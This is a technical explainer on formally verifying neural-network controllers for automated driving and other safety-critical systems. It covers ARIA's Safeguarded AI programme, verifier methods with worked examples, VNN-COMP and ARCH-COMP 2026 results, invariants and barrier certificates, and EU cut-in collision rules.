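The driving project, SAFER-ADS, received £460,000. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes a plan to study how frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could be used safely in a complete automated driving system. The team would simulate real-world scenarios and examine what changes when safety methods for narrow tasks, such as classifying objects, are applied to AI with a much broader role. It would also write a safety case compatible with current automotive standards.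 Both universities' announcements describe plans as of April 2025 and report no results.

ARIA changed the programme before its second phase of applications began. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear anyway, so ARIA cancelled that part and expanded its work on general tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

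ARIA also changed the programme's applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects could continue to their scheduled end, but the planned second phase for physical systems would not go ahead. ARIA has instead given £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of software and hardware. In 2024 it had left verified software out of its call because the AI community already considered such software possible and valuable.

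*Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives another reason for the change. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Energy and transport remain on the list of later applications, and ARIA may open another call in 2027, the programme's final year.

The revised thesis also gives specifications a larger role. Ammann expects AI to produce far more proofs than humans could read, with a small, trusted program checking each one. Trust would then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans would still have to examine. The programme is therefore funding tools that point out hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Ammann also notes that a regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

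## How a verifier proves a property of a network

The simplest claims to prove about a neural network are open-loop properties, which leave out the car or grid it controls. Such a claim has the form

f(x) ≤ c for every input x in a set X

where f is an output of the network and c is its limit. A counterexample is an input in X that breaks the limit.

Engineers can combine many limits into one query. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a few extra ReLU units can compute the smallest of many safety margins. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, use this method to check all of a network's limits at once.

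### A network with two units

Consider a network with one input, d, which lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(d) − 2 ReLU(d − 0.5)

The claim that y never exceeds 0.6 is true, because y rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first half of the range and falls back to 0 in the second. This is easy to see on a graph when the network has one input, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to reach the conclusion by calculation.

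The crudest way is to calculate an interval for each unit. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second unit's between 0 and 0.5. The lowest value of y is then 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, and the highest is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim. They include the case where the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, which cannot occur because the first unit outputs 1 only when d = 1, and the second then outputs 0.5.

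Splitting the range at d = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit outputs zero, so y = d. Above 0.5 both units are positive, so y = d − 2(d − 0.5) = 1 − d. In both halves y lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves the claim. The verifier has to simplify the formula before it calculates the bounds, because using separate intervals for the two units in the upper half would still give a maximum of 1.

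A linear relaxation proves the claim without a split. It replaces a unit by straight lines that the unit's output never crosses. The first unit needs no replacement because d is never negative, so its output is always d. The second unit's output is never below the line 0.5(d − 0.5), and therefore

y ≤ d − 2 × 0.5(d − 0.5) = 0.5

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but the resulting upper bound on y is the larger of α and 1 − α. The verifier can prove the claim with a slope from 0.4 to 0.6, but with a slope of 0 or 1 it can prove only that y is at most 1.

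### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound, but they are incomplete because they cannot settle whether y stays below 0.6 for the two-unit network.

Unsoundness is worse in a safety case, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network. SobolBox is deliberately unsound. According to its developer's description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising samples, and reports that the property holds if those outputs are within the limit. This search can miss a narrow peak between the samples.

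A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide whether a property holds only if it has enough time, and engineers set a time limit. If it reaches that limit first, the property remains undecided, as it can with an incomplete verifier.

### Turning the network into constraints

One complete method translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The translation needs one binary variable for each undecided unit, meaning a unit that outputs zero for some inputs in X and a positive number for others. Suppose the unit receives a value h between l (which is negative) and u (which is positive), and outputs z. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the constraints:

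z ≥ 0

z ≥ h

z ≤ u · δ

z ≤ h − l · (1 − δ)

δ = 0 or δ = 1

If δ is 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0. If δ is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal h. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

In the two-unit network only the second unit is undecided, so one binary variable is enough. The engineer adds the constraint y > 0.6, which describes a counterexample, and the solver finds that no values satisfy all the constraints. The engineer can also use the solver to maximize y, which gives 0.5. Cheng and colleagues used this method on their motorway network.

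The bounds l and u must be calculated separately, and tight bounds save time. They can show that a unit is always positive or always zero, in which case it needs no binary variable. The verifier MIPVerify starts with interval bounds, which take little computation, and calculates tighter ones only where they could improve the mixed-integer program.

Another complete method uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether any values meet a combination of logical and arithmetic conditions. Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, lets units break the ReLU rule at first, then tries to repair the violations. For the two-unit network, it might start with d = 1 and an output of 0 from the second unit. This gives y = 1, which looks like a counterexample, but the second unit should output 0.5. Correcting that output reduces y to 0, which is not a counterexample.

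If too many repairs of the same unit fail, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is zero and one where it is positive. Here neither case allows y to exceed 0.5, so the property holds. Splitting only these units saves work, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, also records combinations of unit states that lead to a contradiction and rules out other cases that contain them.

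### Bound propagation

Bound propagation extends the linear relaxation to whole networks. The verifier works through the network layer by layer and replaces each undecided unit by two lines:

αh ≤ z ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

The upper line connects the unit's output at h = l, which is 0, to its output at h = u, which is u. Since sums of linear functions are linear, the verifier gets one linear function that is never below the network's output and another that is never above it. The extreme values of a linear function over a range of inputs are easy to calculate.

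Take again the first output of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network,

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each unit receives a value between −2 and 2, so its upper line is (h + 2)/2. Substituting both lines gives y₁ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. Interval bounds give 8, and the true maximum is 6. Bound propagation could therefore prove a limit of 7.5 for this network but not one of 6.5.

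The method is sound but incomplete, and its errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer. It is fast because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do in parallel. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT and CORA, instead use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms. Units that depend on the same input share error terms, which preserves much of the relationship between their values that is lost when each has its own interval.

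### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses these fast bounds in a complete method. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole query. If they do not settle it, the verifier splits the query into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one.

The verifier can split either the inputs or the units. Splitting inputs works well for a network with five inputs, but for an image with 3,072 colour values, halving the range of each value just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. For networks with that many inputs, the verifier usually picks an undecided unit and considers the inputs that make it zero separately from those that make it positive.

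The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is named after two sets of numbers it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. In the two-unit network, adjusting the slope to 0.5 is enough, but the example can also show what β does after a split.

On the branch where the second unit is positive, y = 1 − d. Over the whole input range this has a maximum of 1, at d = 0. That point does not belong to the branch, where d is at least 0.5. With one input the verifier could simply shorten the range, but in a large network the condition for a unit to be positive involves many inputs at once. α,β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound, multiplied by a number β that must not be negative:

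y ≤ 1 − d + β(d − 0.5)

This is valid because d − 0.5 is never negative on the branch. If β is 0, the bound is still 1, but if β is 1, the terms with d cancel and the bound is 0.5. On the other branch, y ≤ d + β(0.5 − d) also gives 0.5 for β = 1. The verifier finds suitable values of β by gradient descent, a step-by-step method that developers also use to train networks. It can stop working on a branch as soon as the bound reaches the required limit. In this example, β = 0.8 is enough to prove a limit of 0.6.

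GPUs can process many branches at the same time. Chevalier and colleagues solved grid problems sometimes more than 100 times faster than Gurobi, a general solver for mixed-integer programs.

Most verifiers also look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. If the limit for the two-unit network were 0.4, a search that starts at d = 0.2 and moves toward higher outputs would soon find one. A single counterexample does not show how much of the input set violates the limit. Backward methods start from the forbidden outputs and calculate which inputs lead to them. Here they would return all values of d between 0.4 and 0.6, or 20% of the range.

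### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known verifier is fast on every ReLU network, and probably none ever will be, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". This problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

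One can show that verification is this hard by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables meets them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when this example condition fails and 0 when it holds.

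A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, the designer adds a copy of the two-unit network for each variable, since its output is zero only at d = 0 and d = 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all the condition units and these copies output zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody has found a way to do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

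The result concerns the worst case. A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of unit states. For 50 units this is about 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking them at a million per second would take about 36 years. Good bounds usually rule out most combinations in large groups. Ladner and colleagues include 100 queries built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100.

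An engineer therefore cannot predict the running time from the network's size alone. For example, a program called ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it has more undecided units but still computes the same function.

Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but the verifier can still run out of time. In a test of six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and timed out on 2,994, or 5%. The worst result came from a widened version of one network. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about two percentage points higher than the original's, but the share of timeouts rose from 7% to 14%.

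### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same queries, using rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of queries in the main track. In 2026 the number grew to 24 sets, which contained 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

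In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes per query. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets:

| Subject | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
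|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
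| Classifying small images with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying larger images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the table but not the hardest to verify. Some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is.

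The 94% figure depends on which queries were included, so it is not the chance that a verifier will solve an engineer's next query. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the queries, and without them the share solved falls to 91%. However, the proposers of some image sets removed queries that simple bound propagation could solve, which made those sets harder. The participants also voted on which sets belonged in the main track.

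Most of the queries test local robustness, which is whether an image or sentence keeps its classification when it changes slightly. Others require an output to stay within a range, such as the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part. Several sets come from driving. In one, a network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network has to estimate that distance to within a small error. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 queries and refuted 12. No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

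### Wrong answers

The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track. One tool, Agate, accounted for 955 of them, and its developer partly blames its poor result on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one, so guessing is a poor strategy if other tools can expose the error.

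The competition's organisers often cannot tell whether a claimed proof is correct. They do not know the right answer to most queries, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but a faulty tool that approved every query would also have received full marks, because the proposers had removed almost all the queries with known counterexamples.

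Two tools can receive full points for opposite answers to the same query. In a secondary set of 50 queries on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one query. This is probably because the organisers tolerate small rounding errors in counterexamples. An engineer preparing a safety case would have to find out which answer is right.

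### Comparison with networks for driving

Driving companies rarely publish the size of their networks, so only a rough comparison is possible. Waymo uses a vision-language network, a type that commonly has more than a billion parameters, although the student version in the car may be smaller. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes in about 150,000 colour values. One camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million colour values, 41 times as many. It is also hard to define which images a property should cover.

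Networks that plan from a short list of positions and speeds are a more realistic target for verification. Cheng and colleagues' largest motorway network, for example, has 240 units and 84 inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units but only five inputs, and three verifiers solved all 186 queries about them within the limit of 116 seconds per query. A current verifier could probably settle the motorway query that timed out in 2017, although the motorway network's larger number of inputs makes the query harder to split.

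## Proving safety over time, with the controlled system included

Each command a network gives a car changes the network's next input. A proof about single outputs doesn't account for this feedback loop. Suppose a verifier proves that a network commands full braking whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away. A car that reaches the 10-metre mark at 20 metres per second still hits the obstacle, because it needs 33.3 metres to stop. All of the network's outputs satisfied the rule, but the earlier ones brought the car to a point where no later output could prevent the collision.

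The timing of the commands also matters. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for tools that verify controlled systems. In one task, a network has half a second to bring a tilted pendulum within a permitted range of angles. Three tools proved that it succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse networks that update their commands continuously, and with continuous updates the pendulum misses the deadline. The network is the same in both cases, so no open-loop property could reveal the difference.

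### Enclosing the states step by step

Reachability analysis encloses the set of states the system can reach at each control step. The tool first bounds the network's outputs over the starting set, for instance by bound propagation. It then applies the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats both steps from that set. It must also enclose the states the system passes through between commands. If none of these enclosures touches the unsafe set, the system cannot reach an unsafe state within the time horizon.

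The enclosures are usually larger than the true reachable sets, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a car is up to 0.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, and at every step the network moves it back by half its deviation, so the true deviation halves each time. A crude tool treats the deviation (−0.5 to 0.5) and the correction (−0.25 to 0.25) as separate intervals, so it allows for a car at the right-hand limit moving further right, which would never happen under this network.

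| Control step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True largest deviation (metres) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Largest deviation in the enclosure (metres) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres of room on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. From the second step on, the tool can no longer prove that the car stays in its lane, even though the car is moving closer to the centre.

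Better tools keep track of how the correction depends on the deviation. If a tool can show that the correction is always within 0.05 metres of half the deviation, it can halve the enclosure at each step and add 0.05 metres. The largest deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.2 metres, and approaches 0.1. The competition's tools do this with more elaborate descriptions of sets, such as polynomials with an added error term. But most real equations of motion are nonlinear, so each step adds a new approximation error, which the next step may enlarge.

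Splitting the starting set makes these errors smaller but requires more calculations. To prove that a network brings a small quadcopter to the right height, the tool CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. CORA, which describes the sets differently, took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting set 100 times narrower in six of its dimensions.

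### What reachability tools can prove in 2026

The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 tasks, with systems of 2 to 12 state variables. The networks had at most five hidden layers and no more than a thousand units. The table shows some of the tasks:

| Task | State variables | Time horizon | Control steps | Tools with a proof | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four | 0.1 s |
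| Steering a simple car model to a target | 4 | 10 s | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 7 s |
| Steadying a cart on a spring | 4 | 20 s | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 3 s |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 135 s |
| Bringing a four-rotor aircraft to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 33 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | None for the full starting set | – |
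| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | 40 | None for the full starting set | – |

The number of control steps is often more informative than the number of seconds. The cart on a spring has the longest horizon of any task that a tool solved in full, but its network makes only 20 decisions in that time. The network that balances the pole makes 500, and CORA could prove its property only for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each dimension. Half an hour of driving at ten decisions a second requires 18,000 decisions.

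The spacecraft shows that a system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew explosively over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. JuliaReach's developers proved that the spacecraft obeys the rule after they halved the range of starting speeds.

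The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. The organisers also provided a second network for the robot, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. All four tools verified this network, and CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

Reachability analysis needs equations of motion and limits on everything the network does not control. It can allow for many possible actions by other drivers, but a wider range of actions makes the enclosure grow faster. The cruise-control task avoids this problem by fixing what the car in front does. That car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and receives a constant command to decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The car in front is then still travelling at about 23 metres per second. The proof does not cover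 cases where it continues braking after that or brakes harder from the start.

The aircraft collision avoidance task shows how much such a choice can matter. A network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice. None of the tools checked every sequence of choices. If the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, it stays far enough from the other aircraft when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but gets too close when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings them closest together.

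### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate has no time horizon. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state, so that the states the system can reach have values of zero or less and the unsafe states have positive values. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
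- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to cross the boundary where B is zero. It cannot do so because B is falling there. The engineer can check the last condition without working out the system's path. If the equations of motion are dx/dt = f(x), the condition is

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

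where ∇B lists how fast B changes with each state variable.

For the braking car, suppose the network reads the distance continuously and still orders full braking, at 6 metres per second squared, at 50 metres or less. With gap d and speed v, one possible function is

B = v²/10 − d

At the start, v is 20 and d is at least 50, so B is at most −10. In a collision, d is zero or less while the car is moving, so B is positive. Where B is zero, d equals v²/10, which is at most 40 metres, so the car is braking. The first term of B then changes at a rate of −1.2v and the second at v, so B changes at −0.2v, which is negative as long as the car is moving. All three conditions hold, so the car never hits the obstacle.

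This certificate depends on the obstacle standing still. If it rolls towards the car at 2 metres per second, B changes at 2 − 0.2v. At speeds below 10 metres per second this rate is positive, so the last condition fails. The engineer then has to find another function or change the network.

The hard part is finding a suitable function, which Zhao and colleagues do with machine learning. They train two networks together, one to control the system and one to serve as B. The training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states, and a solver then checks the conditions for all states. In one example, a car drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. The controller has 5 hidden units and the barrier network has 10. The model contains no other traffic and no disturbances. If it included disturbances, the last condition would have to hold for every disturbance that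 the specification permits.

### Reducing unlimited time to one query

An invariant can turn a claim about unlimited time into an open-loop property, which an ordinary verifier can check. The braking car, which again reads the distance every 0.5 seconds, shows how. Its safety margin is the gap minus the distance it needs to stop:

m = d − v²/12

Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Holding the speed for one control cycle reduces the margin by v/2, the distance the car covers in that time. The states with a margin of at least zero therefore form an invariant if the network commands full braking whenever the margin is less than v/2.

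At 20 metres per second, the network must therefore brake fully whenever the gap is between 33.3 and 43.3 metres. The car may hold its speed for another cycle if the gap is larger, and is already outside the invariant if the gap is smaller.

The verifier only has to check the rule for all speeds up to 20 metres per second and the corresponding gaps, without simulating any motion. If the rule holds, a car that starts in the invariant is still in it after one cycle, and therefore after every later cycle. The network that brakes at 50 metres passes, but one that brakes at 40 metres fails. At a gap of 42 metres, for example, the second network holds its speed, and at the next reading the gap is 32 metres, which is too short.

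A failed check does not always mean that the car can crash, because an invariant usually contains states that the car never enters. A network fails the check if it brakes at a gap of 50 metres but releases the brakes at exactly 34 metres and 20 metres per second, even though the car is always going slower than 20 metres per second by the time the gap is 34 metres.

### A proved envelope for cruise control

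*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. Engineers first write a control envelope, which specifies the commands a controller may give in each state. They write it in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that act on continuously changing systems. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time.

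In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let g be the gap, s the speed at which it closes, b the strongest braking and T the longest time between two commands. The invariant requires that g is positive and at least s²/(2b). The envelope gives the controller three options:

- It may always brake as hard as possible.
- It may keep its speed if g − Ts > s²/(2b), so that it can still stop closing the gap after the next command.
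- It may choose any other acceleration if the same is true of the gap and closing speed at the end of the cycle, and the cars do not touch in between.

With b = 6, T = 0.5 and s = 20, keeping the speed requires a gap of more than 43.3 metres, as for the braking car.

A program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that describes the permitted commands. The verifier then checks whether any state in the invariant leads the network to give a command that violates this formula. If none does, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network. After retraining, engineers have to repeat this check but not the proof of the envelope.

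The query contains squares of speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The researchers' tool, N3V, encloses the curves between straight lines and splits the problem into linear queries, 20 of them for cruise control. If the verifier reports a counterexample, N3V checks the exact formula in the surrounding region where the ReLU network is linear. This removes counterexamples that exist only because of the straight-line approximation and makes the method complete as well as sound.

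The researchers trained one cruise-control network with two layers of 64 units and another with four. Each N3V analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. Using N3V, they found that the larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes. They retrained it with extra practice in the unsafe regions. N3V then proved the retrained network safe for unlimited time, except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was low. The researchers suggest a conventional emergency brake for those cases.

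They also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states that N3V had covered. One tool, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the others reached no conclusion. N3V had covered all the states in 124 seconds. Much of the difficulty for reachability tools occurs at the edge of the invariant, where the car can only just stop, so any overestimate of the states it can reach appears to include a crash. When the researchers left out the states near the edge, one setting of NNV reported even the network with known crashes as safe.

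The result is still far from a proof about a real car. Teuber and colleagues set the strongest braking to 100 without stating units. If they mean metres per second squared, that is more than ten times what ordinary tyres achieve. The proof also assumes that the car in front never brakes, which leaves out a common cause of rear-end collisions. An envelope can allow for that braking, but it would need its own proof.

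### Aircraft and airships

The same researchers applied N3V to eight networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 270 units. The last advice the pilot received determines which network is active. The researchers reused a published proof for the envelope. The unsafe set contains all near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

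N3V proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each: the ones active after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend". For each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice, and the full analysis took about four to five and a half hours. In one case, a network's advice to the pilot changed from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

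The two proofs cover only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. When it climbs or descends, even these two networks can give unsafe advice. The analysis also leaves out the message "clear of conflict", so it does not show that the networks warn the pilot whenever they should.

A third case was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Its network completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew the gusts at random, so the sequences that cause a crash almost never occurred, whereas the envelope allowed any sequence of gusts within the stated limits.

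Teuber and colleagues report that related methods that prove safety over unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 units in similar settings. Their method handles larger networks, but it needs an expert to find an envelope and prove it safe.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Allowing other agents to do anything within set limits can make it impossible to prove a system safe. For example, if two pilots may choose any plausible acceleration, some sequence of choices, however unlikely, probably leads to a collision. Reachability analysis would then classify the system as unsafe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

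They divide the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verifier determines which pieces of advice the network can give anywhere in it. The program assigns a probability of 1 to the cells that contain a near mid-air collision and works backwards from them:

P(c) = max over a of [ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′) ]

Here c is a cell and a is any advice the network can give there. Outcome i of the pilots' reactions has probability pᵢ, and the inner maximum is over all cells c′ that this outcome can lead to. The formula uses the worst advice and the worst next cell, so P(c) is never below the true probability.

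As an invented example, suppose the network can advise "climb" or "descend" in a cell, and three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the worst next cells after "climb" have collision probabilities of 2%, 1% and 10%, the weighted average is 3.3%. If those after "descend" have 4%, 3% and 5%, it is 3.9%. The program assigns the higher figure, 3.9%, to the whole cell, even if the network advises "descend" only in one corner.

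With large cells, these worst cases add up until the bound is useless. In a simplified version of the problem, the first division into cells gave a bound of 100%. The program then split cells wherever the probabilities of the possible next cells differed widely, which lowered the bound to about 3%, with 8.9 million cells.

A proof for the full problem shows that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Each network has 125 units and takes four inputs.

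The 6% risk is for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending steeply, not for ordinary flights. If both fly level, the bound is 4.73%. This is close to simulation results, so much of it seems to come from the assumed pilot rather than from the method. After most advice, this pilot reacts a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. To turn the bound into a risk per flight hour, engineers would also need to know how often such encounters happen.

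The other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed, whatever the first aircraft does. The guarantee therefore does not cover a pilot who reacts to the first aircraft and turns the same way.

The number of cells can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues name automated driving as a future application, but consider the method unsuitable for networks that take images as input.

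## Specifying unreachable collisions for a car

Engineers can turn a rule in the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 almost directly into a claim about unreachable collisions. The rule covers cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or how long the vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. It is measured from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane.

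### The cut-in rule

The threshold is

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time the car needs to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For most vehicles the regulation sets β to 6 metres per second squared, ρ to 0.1 seconds and τ to 0.3 seconds.

If the car is closing at 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres before the brakes respond and by another 2.5 metres because braking force takes time to build up. Full braking then needs 23.1 metres to remove the closing speed. The total of 27.3 metres corresponds to a time to collision of 1.64 seconds. If the vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation uses a gentler braking rate of 2.4 metres per second squared, and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds.

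At this closing speed, a collision must be unreachable if the other vehicle enters the lane 28 metres ahead, but may be unavoidable if it enters 27 metres ahead. In the second case, the car may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

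The formula works only if the other vehicle keeps its speed. Suppose the automated car is driving at 100 kilometres per hour and the other vehicle cuts in at 40, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The automated car needs a gap of about 61 metres instead of 27. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, explicitly states the assumption that the other vehicle keeps its speed. Its threshold has the same form but allows 0.35 seconds for the reaction and the build-up of the brakes together, compared with 0.25 in the EU regulation. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the EU rule therefore covers cut-ins that are 1.7 metres closer.

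Wet roads are a bigger difficulty, because the EU rule applies "independently of environmental conditions". A car that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared and starts braking 27.3 metres from the other vehicle hits it with a closing speed of 42 kilometres per hour. The car could start braking as soon as it detects the other vehicle moving sideways, up to 0.72 seconds earlier, but this prevents a collision only at closing speeds up to about 31 kilometres per hour. Above that, it has to steer around the vehicle or approach slower traffic more slowly in the rain.

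The same part of the regulation deals with other kinds of collision on urban and rural roads:

| Situation | Collisions the car must avoid | Collisions the rule tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | All, up to that vehicle's full braking performance, unless another vehicle has cut in | Those in which the vehicle ahead stops faster than its brakes allow |
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | Those with a pedestrian at up to 5 km/h, if the car is driving at up to 60 km/h | Some of those with faster pedestrians |
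| A cyclist crosses in plain view | Those with a cyclist at up to 15 km/h, if the car is driving at up to 60 km/h | Some of those with faster cyclists |
| A pedestrian or cyclist appears from behind an obstruction | None | Those in which the car reduces its impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

The last row of the table covers a child who runs out from behind a parked van. A car that would otherwise hit the child at 50 kilometres per hour satisfies this rule if it brakes to 30 before impact. A manufacturer could therefore prove that its car meets every rule in the table without showing whether the child would survive.

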